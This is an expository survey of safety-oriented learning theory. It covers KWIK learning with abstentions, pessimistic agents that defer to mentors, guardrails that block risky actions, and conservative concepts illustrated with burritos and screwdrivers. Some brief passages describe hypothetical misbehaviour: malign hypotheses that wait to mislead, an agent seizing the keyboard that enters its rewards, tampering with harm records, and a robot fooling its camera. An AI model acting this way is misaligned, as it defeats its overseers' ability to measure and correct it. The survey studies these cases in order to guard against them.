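In 2010, Sayedi and colleagues proposed letting the learner make some mistakes. If it may make one, the number of abstentions falls from $|H| - 1$ to about $\sqrt{2|H|}$. In a slightly cruder version of their method, the learner counts how many rules in the version space give each answer. If fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ rules are in the minority, the learner gives the majority's answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention before the first mistake removes at least $\sqrt{|H|}$ rules, so there are at most $\sqrt{|H|}$ such abstentions. A mistake means that the target was in the minority, so fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ rules remain, and the learner can use ordinary enumeration from then on. The learner therefore abstains at most $2\sqrt{|H|}$ times in total.

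If $k$ mistakes are allowed, the corresponding limit is $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$. For a class of 10,000 rules, the learner might abstain 9,999 times with no mistakes allowed, about 141 times with one and 40 times with three. With 13 allowed, it never has to abstain, because it can always follow the majority of the remaining rules, and each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

The method has to count rules one by one, which takes too long if there are exponentially many. Sayedi and colleagues found faster methods for some classes of rules. One handles rules that answer "yes" if any of certain features is present. When no feature known to count is present and exactly one uncertain feature is, the learner abstains, and the label then shows whether that feature counts. When two or more uncertain features are present, the learner answers "yes", and if that is wrong, none of them counts. Each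 abstention settles one feature and each mistake settles at least two, so with $n$ features, a learner that makes $M$ mistakes abstains at most $n - 2M$ times.

These results assume that the learner sees the correct label after every prediction, whereas in the original KWIK protocol it sees one only after abstaining. This difference matters for a system in use because the learner that says "no" to everything makes just one mistake if someone corrects it, but without corrections it is wrong every time the special input appears. The budget also counts all mistakes equally. Misclassifying one photograph may be acceptable if it saves thousands of questions, but a single catastrophic action is harder to justify that way.

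*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) works out the best possible trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for any given class of rules. It assumes an adversary who chooses both the inputs and the labels, provided that at least one rule in the class still fits. The extended dimension is the largest number of rounds in which this adversary can force a mistake or an abstention from a deterministic learner that may make at most $k$ mistakes. The paper's algorithm achieves this number by calculating the worst case for the rest of the game after each possible response. With $k = 0$, the dimension measures how hard a class is for a KWIK learner. Li and colleagues had listed finding such a measure as an open problem, and the extended dimension solves it for noise-free yes-or-no questions.

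### When no rule is exactly right

None of this helps if the target is outside the class, and Li and colleagues left that as an open problem too. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, studied a version of KWIK learning in which even the best available model may have some error. An efficient learner in this sense still yields an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, but they found that learning can be "substantially slower" than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

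Zhang and Chaudhuri relax realizability differently, assuming the truth differs from some rule in the class on at most $l$ inputs. They prove that for some finite classes, any learner that abstains only finitely often must make at least $l$ mistakes. For example, suppose the class contains only the rule that labels every input "yes". An adversary presents one new input after another and labels it "yes" whenever the learner abstains. Eventually the learner runs out of abstentions and has to answer. If it answers "yes", the adversary makes that input an exception and labels it "no". If it answers "no", the adversary follows the rule and labels the input "yes". The learner is wrong in both cases, and the adversary can repeat this until the learner has made $l$ mistakes.

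When the number of inputs is finite, the learner can avoid mistakes, but because it has to be exactly right about every input, knowing that its model is nearly right helps little. If the model may be wrong about one input, the learner can't rule out that the next new input is that one, so it may have to abstain on every new input. With 30 yes-or-no features, that is more than a billion abstentions to learn a rule that was almost completely known at the start.

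*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) takes a different approach, allowing mistakes and assigning separate penalties to mistakes and abstentions. KWIK learning corresponds to an infinite penalty for mistakes. The guarantees concern *regret*, the difference between the learner's total penalty and that of the best available alternative in hindsight. They don't require realizability, but they are weaker as a result. If the best rule in a class is wrong about 1% of cases, a learner with almost no regret relative to that rule could still make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions.

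MIRI's talk describes a Bayesian attempt at the same problem. The system has a prior $Q$, a probability for each rule before it sees any data, and an unknown better prior $P$ describes how the true rule actually arises. The assumption, known as a "grain of truth", is that for some number $k$ and every rule $f$,

$$Q(f) \ge \frac{1}{k} P(f).$$

The system's beliefs then contain the right ones as a component with weight $1/k$, although the system doesn't know which component that is. So $Q$ gives any sequence of labels at least $1/k$ of the probability that $P$ gives it. Over the entire run, the total surprise of predictions from $Q$ is therefore at most $\log_2 k$ bits higher than that of predictions from $P$, which is about 10 bits for $k = 1{,}000$.

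That is a strong result for average performance, but it does not determine when the surprises come, and one could coincide with a decision that matters. MIRI reported initial results suggesting that a system could avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings under this assumption, and described the work as unfinished. A grain of truth is still a form of realizability, because if $Q$ gives a rule zero probability, the inequality holds only if $P$ does too.

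### Abstaining after training

In many applications, a classifier trains once on a fixed set of examples and then has to decide which new inputs to answer, and nobody labels the ones it skips. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) apply the enumeration idea to this setting. Under their "unanimity principle", the system predicts only when all models consistent with its training data give the same output. They used it for semantic parsing, which turns questions in ordinary language into logical formulas that a computer can evaluate.

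Their class contains infinitely many models, so the system can't check each one. For linear models it is enough to compare two that fit the training data, one of them chosen at random. The two agree on an input if the training data determine its output, and otherwise they almost surely differ. The KWIK learner drew the same distinction between the roads (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Khani and colleagues prove that every prediction the system makes is correct, even if the training examples come from an adversary, provided that the model family contains the true model. But the system gets no labels for the inputs it skips, so it never learns to answer them, and there is no limit on how often it abstains on new kinds of input.

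A more recent method, *STAND*, also keeps many classifiers that fit the same data. It learns the "if" part of if-then rules when a person teaches a program interactively from a few examples. It represents the space of consistent classifiers compactly and uses it to estimate its own progress and find areas that need more training. In its developers' tests on small data sets, it did better than random forests and ordinary version spaces, and it accurately estimated when its performance on held-out examples was improving. This is useful evidence that a learner can track the limits of what it has learned in practice. But held-out examples can share the gaps in the training data, as the photographs from the same two days did.

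*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the new inputs to be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary. The learner gets a batch of these inputs, unlabelled, along with labelled examples from one distribution. It first trains a classifier on the labelled examples, then searches for another classifier in the same class that agrees with the first on the training data but differs from it on many of the test inputs. It abstains wherever the two differ, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

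This would work on the tanks, where Hanneke's measure could not, because the search covers the test inputs as well as the training distribution. If the test batch contained many bright, empty forests and the class included both "tank" and "bright", the learner would find that the two rules disagree on those pictures and abstain. For classes that are not too complex, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the learner makes few errors on the test batch and rarely abstains on inputs from the original distribution. Their main guarantee still holds only if the true rule is in the class, and it allows a small error rate, whereas a KWIK learner is allowed no errors. The guarantee also does not limit abstentions on inputs from outside the original distribution, so an adversary who supplies only unfamiliar pictures can make the learner abstain on all of them.

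## Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

A classifier that abstains usually loses little by waiting for an answer, but an agent can take actions that can't be undone. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible environments. In one, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 each round, while action $b$ leads to what Kosoy calls a *trap*, a state where every later reward is 0. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can find out only by acting, and whichever action it tries first leads to the trap in one of the two.

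Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps or that the environment restarts after each attempt. Neither assumption suits surgery or rescue work, unless a simulation can capture everything that matters. The alternative is to let the agent hand some decisions to a person, known in different papers as a mentor, an advisor or a demonstrator. This resembles a KWIK learner's abstention, except that the mentor acts on the agent's behalf and the agent learns from the mentor's action.

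### What a grain of truth buys

MIRI's grain-of-truth assumption, $Q(f) \ge P(f)/k$, relates the system's prior $Q$ to an unknown better prior $P$. Because it holds for every rule $f$, it also holds for any event whose probability depends on the rule, such as a catastrophe under a given plan. Therefore

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le k \, Q(\text{catastrophe}).$$

A system can keep the risk according to $P$ below 1% by rejecting every plan whose risk according to $Q$ is above $0.01/k$. For $k = 1{,}000$, that limit is one chance in 100,000, so the system will probably reject many safe plans too. MIRI's write-up points to later work on the problem, including Christiano's "Learning with Catastrophes" and two results by Taylor and Ryan Carey, "Bias-Detecting Online Learners" and "Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes".

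The inequality applies to plans that the system judges before any data arrive. If the agent learns as it goes, the data might also mislead it. Suppose one hypothesis is true and starts with weight $w$, so that $k = 1/w$. Unlucky data can lower its weight, but with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the weight never falls below $\delta w$. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a stock price. The inverse of the true hypothesis's weight never rises on average, like the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a stock had more than a 5% chance of growing twentyfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and waiting for that to happen. So a true hypothesis that starts at 1 in 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 1 in 20,000, and an agent that considers every hypothesis at or above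 that level will probably never exclude the true one.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent along these lines. Its hypotheses are world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow from any series of actions. The agent takes the most probable models, one after another, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It is pessimistic in that it judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives it, and it chooses the plan for which this value is highest.

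Suppose a delivery robot can either cross a frozen lake or walk round it, and it has three models of the ice:

| World-model | Weight | Value of crossing | Value of walking round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick ice | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Thick ice under deep snow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thin ice | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average value of crossing is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.78$, so an agent that maximized expected reward would cross. A pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.5$ considers only the first model and also crosses. With $\beta = 0.8$ it considers the first two, and the worst value of crossing is 0.8, so it still crosses. With $\beta = 0.95$ it has to include the thin-ice model, the worst value of crossing drops to 0, and the robot walks round. The choice changes at $\beta = 0.9$ because the combined weight of the first two models no longer exceeds $\beta$.

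A robot that always walked around the ice might never learn that it was thick, so the agent sometimes defers to its mentor. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers whenever its pessimistic value is 0, which means that every plan might be ruinous. If the robot with $\beta = 0.95$ is sure that the mentor would cross, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, it defers about one time in six. When the mentor crosses safely, the thin-ice model loses its weight.

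Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent considers countably many world-models and mentor policies, and that the true ones are among them. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, $\mu$ the true world, and $\mu_E$ a world identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens, after which every reward is 0. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no data can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their weights stays at its initial value, $c_E$. If $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent considers, any plan that starts by causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent either does something else or defers. The probability that the agent itself ever causes $E$ for the first time is therefore at most

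$$\frac{1 - \beta}{c_E \, w(\mu)}.$$

The designers don't need to know how to describe $E$, as long as the agent's class of world-models includes $\mu_E$.

But the threshold may have to be extreme. If the true world starts with a weight of one in a million and $\mu_E$ is a million times less likely than that, a risk below 1% requires $1 - \beta = 10^{-14}$. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while first would raise the weight of the true world. But this wouldn't change $c_E$, because $\mu_E$ fits the mentor's data as well as the true world does.

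The theorem applies whether $E$ is good or bad. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first accident of some kind would also avoid producing the first cure for a disease unless the mentor took the decisive step, assuming the two events were equally simple to describe. The agent can still outperform its mentor with familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 1/2. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent picks the better action more than half the time in the long run.

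### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that has no rewards and only tries to act as a human demonstrator would. Its hypotheses are models of the demonstrator. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all the more probable ones. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if it keeps two models, one that gives "left" 70% and "right" 30% and another that gives each 50%, it goes left with probability 50%, right with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%.

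In their toy test, the demonstrator chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a client leaves if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The agent had $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ models of the demonstrator and used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Only three-eighths of the steps involve a client's request, so the agent asked for help with roughly 4% of the decisions.

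The guarantee assumes that the true model of the demonstrator is in the class, with starting weight $w$. The agent then never drops that model, with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. As long as it keeps the true model, the agent is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action by itself, so it never does anything by itself that the demonstrator would certainly not do.

There is also a limit on questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of $\theta_t^3$ over all time is at most

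$$|\mathcal{A}| \, \alpha^{-3} \left( \frac{24}{w} + 12 \right).$$

The agent therefore asks questions less often over time, although it may never stop. In the restaurant test, with equal starting weights, this limit is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. That is too large to be informative about a run of 32,768 steps, so the theorem on questions doesn't explain the agent's good record there.

### Hypotheses that predict well until an error would pay

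The agreement rule also helps against *malign hypotheses*. If hypotheses can be arbitrary programs, one of them might contain a planner that predicts correctly until a wrong prediction would bring about something it favours. Past accuracy can't reveal such a hypothesis, because it hasn't made any errors yet. A learner that followed only its most probable hypothesis could take a harmful action as soon as the malign one became the most probable.

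Under the agreement rule, a malign hypothesis can't by itself make the agent take a harmful action, because the true model is also in the set and gives that action little or no probability. The malign hypothesis can only lower the probabilities of normal actions, which makes the agent ask for help more often.

Each answer reduces the malign hypothesis's weight. Suppose the hypothesis starts with the same weight as a true model that predicts every action of the demonstrator with certainty, and it gives the right action a probability of only one half. The agent asks half the time, and each answer halves the malign hypothesis's weight. After 47 answers, its weight is less than $10^{-14}$ times the true model's, and the agent drops it. A subtler hypothesis can prompt more questions. If it gives the right action a probability of 99%, each answer reduces its weight by only 1%, so it can prompt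 about 3,200 questions over about 320,000 steps. Many such hypotheses could prompt questions one after another, and the questions could come when a delay is dangerous. Like KWIK learning, the defence depends on realizability.

A hypothesis doesn't have to contain a planner to cause similar trouble. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose operators enter its rewards at a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward is whatever number is typed, so the best plan may be to seize the keyboard. In another, the reward is how satisfied the operators are, so seizing the keyboard is presumably worth little. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models gives seizing the keyboard a value no higher than its value under the second model. They offer this example as a motivation for pessimism and don't claim to have solved the problem.

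Bengio and colleagues compare two theories of harm. In one, the harm variable means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that someone has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights don't change. If someone tampers with the records, the false record fits the second theory better, so the first theory, which is correct, loses weight. A system that keeps both theories could still avoid the first act of tampering if the correct theory counts tampering as harmful.

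### What the mentor's choices reveal

Kosoy's agent uses what its advisor might do to infer which actions are safe. The advisor must be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and, in every state, takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$. The agent has a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor. It draws one according to its beliefs and follows that hypothesis's best plan for a while.

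Before each action, the agent checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking the same action. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. If the advisor then takes the doubtful action, the agent can eliminate every hypothesis that ruled it out. If the advisor keeps avoiding the action, the hypothesis that led the agent to consider it loses weight.

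Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy, a harder standard than the mentor's performance. For a planning horizon of $h$ steps, the agent's average loss shrinks in proportion to $h^{-1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows only as $h^{1/4}$. But the bound on the loss grows at least as fast as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound falls below the trivial value of 1 only for horizons beyond about $10^{14}$ steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1.

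Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model the problem without a prior over worlds. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe on that step, so the product of all the payoffs is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes payoffs and learns only from what a mentor does when asked for help. The goal is that, as the number of steps grows, the gap between the mentor's overall chance and the agent's shrinks to zero, and so does the fraction of steps on which the agent asks.

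Provably, no agent can reliably avoid catastrophe in every environment while rarely asking a mentor for help. For example, suppose the possible inputs fall into 10,000 sections, each with one safe action and one that causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average, and there is no pattern across sections in which action is safe. An agent that has asked for help in only a few hundred sections has to guess in the others, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 100,000, while a mentor who knows the safe action in every section never causes one.

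Plaut and colleagues get around this with two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. The second is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with an extra risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two. The agent puts weights on candidate policies and lowers the weights of those that contradict the mentor. It asks for help at random with a small probability, and also whenever it hasn't seen the mentor choose its intended action for a similar input. The weighting keeps mistakes rare, while asking about unfamiliar actions limits the harm from any mistake that does occur.

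Under these assumptions, the gap and the rate of asking both go to zero, but more slowly as the number $n$ of features that describe a situation grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gap after $T$ steps is $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions is $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. After a billion steps with one feature, the gap is 0.001, and the agent has asked on 3% of steps. With ten features, the gap is 0.37, and the agent has asked on 61% of steps.

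The agent's success depends heavily on the similarity assumption. Without it, every departure from the mentor could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can't succeed even with a class of policies that is easy to learn under the usual assumptions. Their agent comes close to the MIRI agenda's goal of "zero significant mistakes" because the assumption makes most of the agent's mistakes insignificant.

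### Blocking actions that might cause harm

Bengio and colleagues put the caution in a separate guardrail, which estimates how likely an action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. When several theories fit the data and one of them is correct, averaging their predictions can understate the probability of harm under the correct theory, but the highest estimate among them cannot. The guardrail excludes less plausible theories with the same $\alpha$ test as in the imitation learner, then uses the highest probability of harm among those that remain. If the true theory has prior weight $w$ and $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, at any step or for any action.

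They also prove a result for a simpler rule, which uses the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. If the data are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk after enough data, although the theorem doesn't determine how much is enough. The rule can be very cautious. In the lake example, suppose the thin-ice model's weight falls to 1% and the risk of sinking is 0.1% under the other models. The thin-ice model still has the highest product, so a guardrail that used this rule would block the crossing.

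Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a small simulated problem. An agent chooses among ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features, and doesn't know which features add to the reward. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the episode, so the agent's objective conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, guardrails with $\alpha$ near 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, they blocked few actions, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, they performed similarly to a guardrail using the ordinary weighted average. The simpler rule was about as cautious as the other rule with a very small $\alpha$.

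The test uses $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ theories with equal prior weights, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024, at the cautious end of the range. For larger values, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous options. When an option had a 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the risk.

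### What can run at realistic scale

None of these guarantees yet covers a system the size of a modern neural network. The Bayesian methods need the weight of every hypothesis after each observation, and nobody knows how to compute these weights efficiently for a rich class of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only with a very simple class of models. The restaurant test was feasible partly because the weights for its 12 unknown probabilities could be calculated separately. Kosoy's algorithm checks its hypotheses one by one and works only with finite numbers of states and actions.

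Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian calculations, but their algorithm still keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the policy class. If the class has a VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of ten, and the problem has one feature and a billion steps, that approximation could contain up to $10^{76}$ policies. Looking for a nearby precedent takes much less computation, and they suggest that an out-of-distribution detector could serve a similar purpose. Their theorem also covers only agents whose performance can be judged on a fixed sequence of inputs. They leave open whether a similar result holds when the agent's actions permanently change its later options and it must also earn high rewards.

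Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the weights and to search for cautious theories. The guardrail would then depend on estimates that could be wrong, and an agent rewarded for getting actions approved might learn to exploit the errors. Their list of open problems includes correcting for this.

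## Conservative concepts

An agent that is careful about its actions still needs to know what to produce, and its examples may describe that too loosely. A *conservative concept* is a simple rule that covers the positive examples and classifies as few other things as possible as positive. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the idea with a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and answers "yes" to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and "no" to 4, 14 and 28. Several rules fit:

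| Rule | New numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and $9^{999}$ |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11 and 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | None |

"All odd numbers" is simple, but it includes numbers that resemble the examples only in being odd. A list of the examples is as narrow as possible, but it includes nothing new. Arbital counts the two middle rules as conservative, with the prime rule narrower and slightly more complicated than the other. With four examples, the list is also simple, and it may be shorter than a definition of "prime". But unlike the definition, the list gets longer with every new example.

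Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to make screwdrivers after seeing scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept tiny screwdrivers. With the narrowest rule, the system might be unable to make any screwdrivers, because it can't duplicate a training example to the precision of the scan.

### Why search makes a loose concept dangerous

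A loose concept matters most when a system searches for the best or cheapest instance. Taylor and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's explanation that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimization often pushes the others to extreme values. Suppose the concept covers a screwdriver's shape but not its length. Halving every dimension saves seven-eighths of the steel, and an even smaller screwdriver would still fit the concept. If the concept also required a length between 10 and 30 cm, the range in the examples, the system would make a 10 cm screwdriver.

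Arbital's "burrito problem" is to get an AI system to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after showing it five burritos and five other things. If none of the negative examples contains botulinum toxin, the simplest rule that fits the examples need not exclude it. The designers could add a burrito containing the toxin as a negative example, but the system might still use ricin, or radioactive iodine if they ruled out ricin too. A conservative concept could exclude all three without anyone having to think of them, because none of the five good burritos contains any.

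Making the concept safer in this way can also rule out acceptable burritos. The five burritos may all lack avocado as well as ricin, and the examples alone don't show why avocado is acceptable and ricin is not. A rule narrow enough to exclude every unfamiliar ingredient would exclude both.

### The methods in the 2016 agenda

Taylor and colleagues object to the obvious method, which is to train a classifier and make whatever it most confidently identifies as a screwdriver. They argue that the training data rarely include the strange objects such a search would find, so the classifier's confidence is weak evidence that those objects are screwdrivers. Nautilus reports that Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune got an image recognizer to identify one picture as a starfish and another as a cheetah, each with at least 99.6% confidence, though the pictures looked like neither to a person.

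Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training set with correct labels. People would have to label many weird objects that may be hard to judge, and networks trained this way still have other adversarial examples. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, has a similar weakness because by default it also learns a simple separation between good and bad cases.

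A generative adversarial network tests products against real examples, but this test may be too strict because a system can often detect differences that it can't remove. If a system that makes screwdrivers doesn't have the exact shades of paint used on the training examples, the test could reject every screwdriver it makes, good or bad.

Dimensionality reduction would relax this by requiring a match only on the important features. But the compression can have its own edge cases. For example, an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them, might give a weird object the same features as a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues thought anomaly detection could catch some of these objects, and suggested combining the two techniques and looking for the limits of the combination.

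The number game also shows the limits of the suggestion to accept only unambiguously positive instances. The first three rules all accept the primes from 3 to 19, so a learner that considered only those rules could safely add 7, 11 and 17. If it also considered a rule that accepts only the four examples, the rules would agree on nothing beyond those four numbers. Such a rule always fits the examples, so the suggestion works only if the learner excludes overly complicated rules. It also depends on realizability, meaning that the correct rule is among those the learner considers. If none of the rules depends on whether a burrito is poisoned, they may all accept a poisoned one.

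### Learning from positive examples alone

In simple cases, a learner can find the unambiguous set without negative examples. Suppose the acceptable lengths of a screwdriver form an unknown interval, and the learner sees $n$ random acceptable lengths. The shortest interval that contains them lies inside the true one, so a learner that accepts only lengths in this shortest interval never accepts a bad one. On average, it wrongly rejects a fraction $2/(n+1)$ of the good ones. If there are $d$ features, each with its own interval, the fraction is at most $2d/(n+1)$, or about 2% for 10,000 screwdrivers and 100 features.

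Other classes have no smallest rule. If each rule accepts everything on one side of a straight line, many rules cover the same points and none lies inside all the others. Researchers are still working out what is learnable in this setting. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees only positive samples but is scored on the original mixture of positive and negative cases. Even a good score would be an average over naturally occurring cases, whereas a system that makes screwdrivers chooses its own cases.

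Jessica Taylor had addressed that problem by July 2015, in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. Let $b(x)$ be the probability of burrito $x$ under a distribution learned from the examples, and $f(x)$ the probability that the system makes it. Her measure, "bits of unnaturalness", depends on the burrito whose probability the system increases the most:

$$u = \log_2 \max_x \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}.$$

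By this definition $f(x)$ is never more than $2^u b(x)$, so for any non-negative cost $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}_f[c] \le 2^u \, \mathbb{E}_b[c].$$

Suppose a machine can print only one in 1,000 of the burritos that $b$ would produce, and samples from those. Then $u$ is about 10, and the expected harm is at most 1,000 times that of an ordinary burrito, even if the designers don't know what the harm would be.

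A strict limit on $u$ could prevent the system from making anything that wasn't nearly identical to an existing burrito, because any new way of making burritos will produce some that the old ways rarely did. The bound also weakens as the system makes more burritos, because the bits add up. If it makes 100 burritos at 10 bits each, the bound for the whole batch is $2^{1000}$ times the ordinary cost. Taylor was concerned that a large batch could reveal most of $f$, which might contain a dangerous message.

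The examples may also share an accidental feature. In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) describes an admittedly contrived case in which a burst of cosmic rays has raised the level of carbon-14 in food, so every training burrito is slightly radioactive. By the time the system makes its own, the level is back to normal and no ordinary burrito fits the learned distribution. A burrito full of tiny machines that filter out carbon-12 would restore the old ratio. If some training burritos had also contained scraps of tin foil, the distribution would allow for metal, and the burrito with the machines would count as more natural than an ordinary one.

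### Drawing the boundary around causes

Two burritos can look identical in a photograph even if only one is poisonous. Arbital therefore proposes applying the concept to the objects that caused the system's observations, as the system models them, rather than to the images. Taylor and colleagues describe a system whose task is to put food in a room. It learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. A printed picture of a sandwich and a rock of the right weight could make all three indicate food.

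One proposal is to compare situations by features that predict future observations. A picture of a sandwich may look the same to a camera as a real one, but moving the camera would reveal the paper. This comparison fails if the system connects its sensors to a simulation that looks like a room with a real sandwich however it moves the camera. Taylor and colleagues propose that the features should also be unable to change abruptly. Just before entering the simulation, the system could still look around and see that there was no sandwich, so its features would be far from those of a real sandwich. Because they could not change abruptly, they would still be far away just after it entered. The idea still needed a formal treatment and experiments.

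A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a case reported by the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot, then to achieve what it recognized as success. The robot put the block where it only looked, in the camera images, as if it were in the slot. According to the comment, the researchers probably fixed this by adding data on the positions of the robot's joints. Taylor and colleagues doubt that adding sensors will be enough for a highly capable system, which may find a way to fool all of the sensors.

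*Conservative planning* applies the same caution to how the system achieves its goal. A conservative planner prefers plans that resemble previously approved ones or the usual ways of producing the result, so it would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building molecular machines. If the best plan needed an unusual step, the system could flag that step and ask the user before taking it.

Conservative concepts and conservative plans can conflict. As a commenter on Taylor's post points out, an atom-by-atom copy of a training burrito would fit the narrowest concept, but making it would require nanotechnology. Both can also succeed and still produce an outcome nobody wants. If the training examples are smiling faces, a conservative concept might require living people who feel pleasure, and a conservative plan might be to give them heroin. Arbital describes this as closer to the intended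 goal than tiny molecular smiley faces, but not a solution.

### A heavier penalty on false positives

Readers of Arbital's article asked whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier with a large penalty for false positives. One of them wrote this as

$$\text{loss} = 100(1-\lambda)\,FP + (1-\lambda)\,FN + \lambda R,$$

where $FP$ and $FN$ are the rates of false positives and false negatives, $R$ is a penalty for complexity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier tries to avoid false positives. His concern was that the training data may be ambiguous in ways the user doesn't know about.

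The number game supports him. "All odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven labelled numbers, so both error rates are zero. It is also the simplest rule, so it has the lowest loss. Changing 100 to a million makes no difference, because the formula penalizes false positives only on labelled numbers.

*Conservative classifiers* starts with a classifier whose expected loss on typical training inputs is at most 1. For a single input $x$ with probability $p(x)$, this guarantees only that the loss is at most $1/p(x)$, so the loss on a one-in-a-million input could be as high as a million. The paper proposes that the classifier abstain when an input differs too much from the training data.

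A more direct remedy is to penalize the size of the concept. Alex Turner's *Open Category Classification* adds a term based on the fraction of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known category rather than to "unknown". This penalty would count against "all odd numbers" even without further labels. For images, the raw fraction would be too small to matter, so the designer has to rescale it.

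The reader who wrote the formula also suggested that any real difference between conservatism and ordinary classification would come from ambiguity detection and KWIK learning. That seems right, since those methods respond to cases whose classification the labels don't determine.

### The burrito judge

Christiano's deeper objection was that a good learner might not need a separate notion of conservatism. In *To me, the most natural way*, Christiano (2016) proposed keeping a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and making whatever is most likely to be a burrito. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be equivalent to conservatism. If the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the system might make a burrito far fresher than ordinary ones.

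Suppose one hypothesis has 99% of the weight and gives an ordinary burrito a probability of 0.98 and a bizarrely fresh one 0.9999. A rival with 1% of the weight gives them 0.98 and 0, respectively. The weighted averages are 0.98 and about 0.99, so a system that goes by the average makes the bizarre burrito, while a pessimistic system would make the ordinary one. Yudkowsky allowed that trying to satisfy every hypothesis might amount to conservatism, if one were imaginative enough about which hypotheses to consider.

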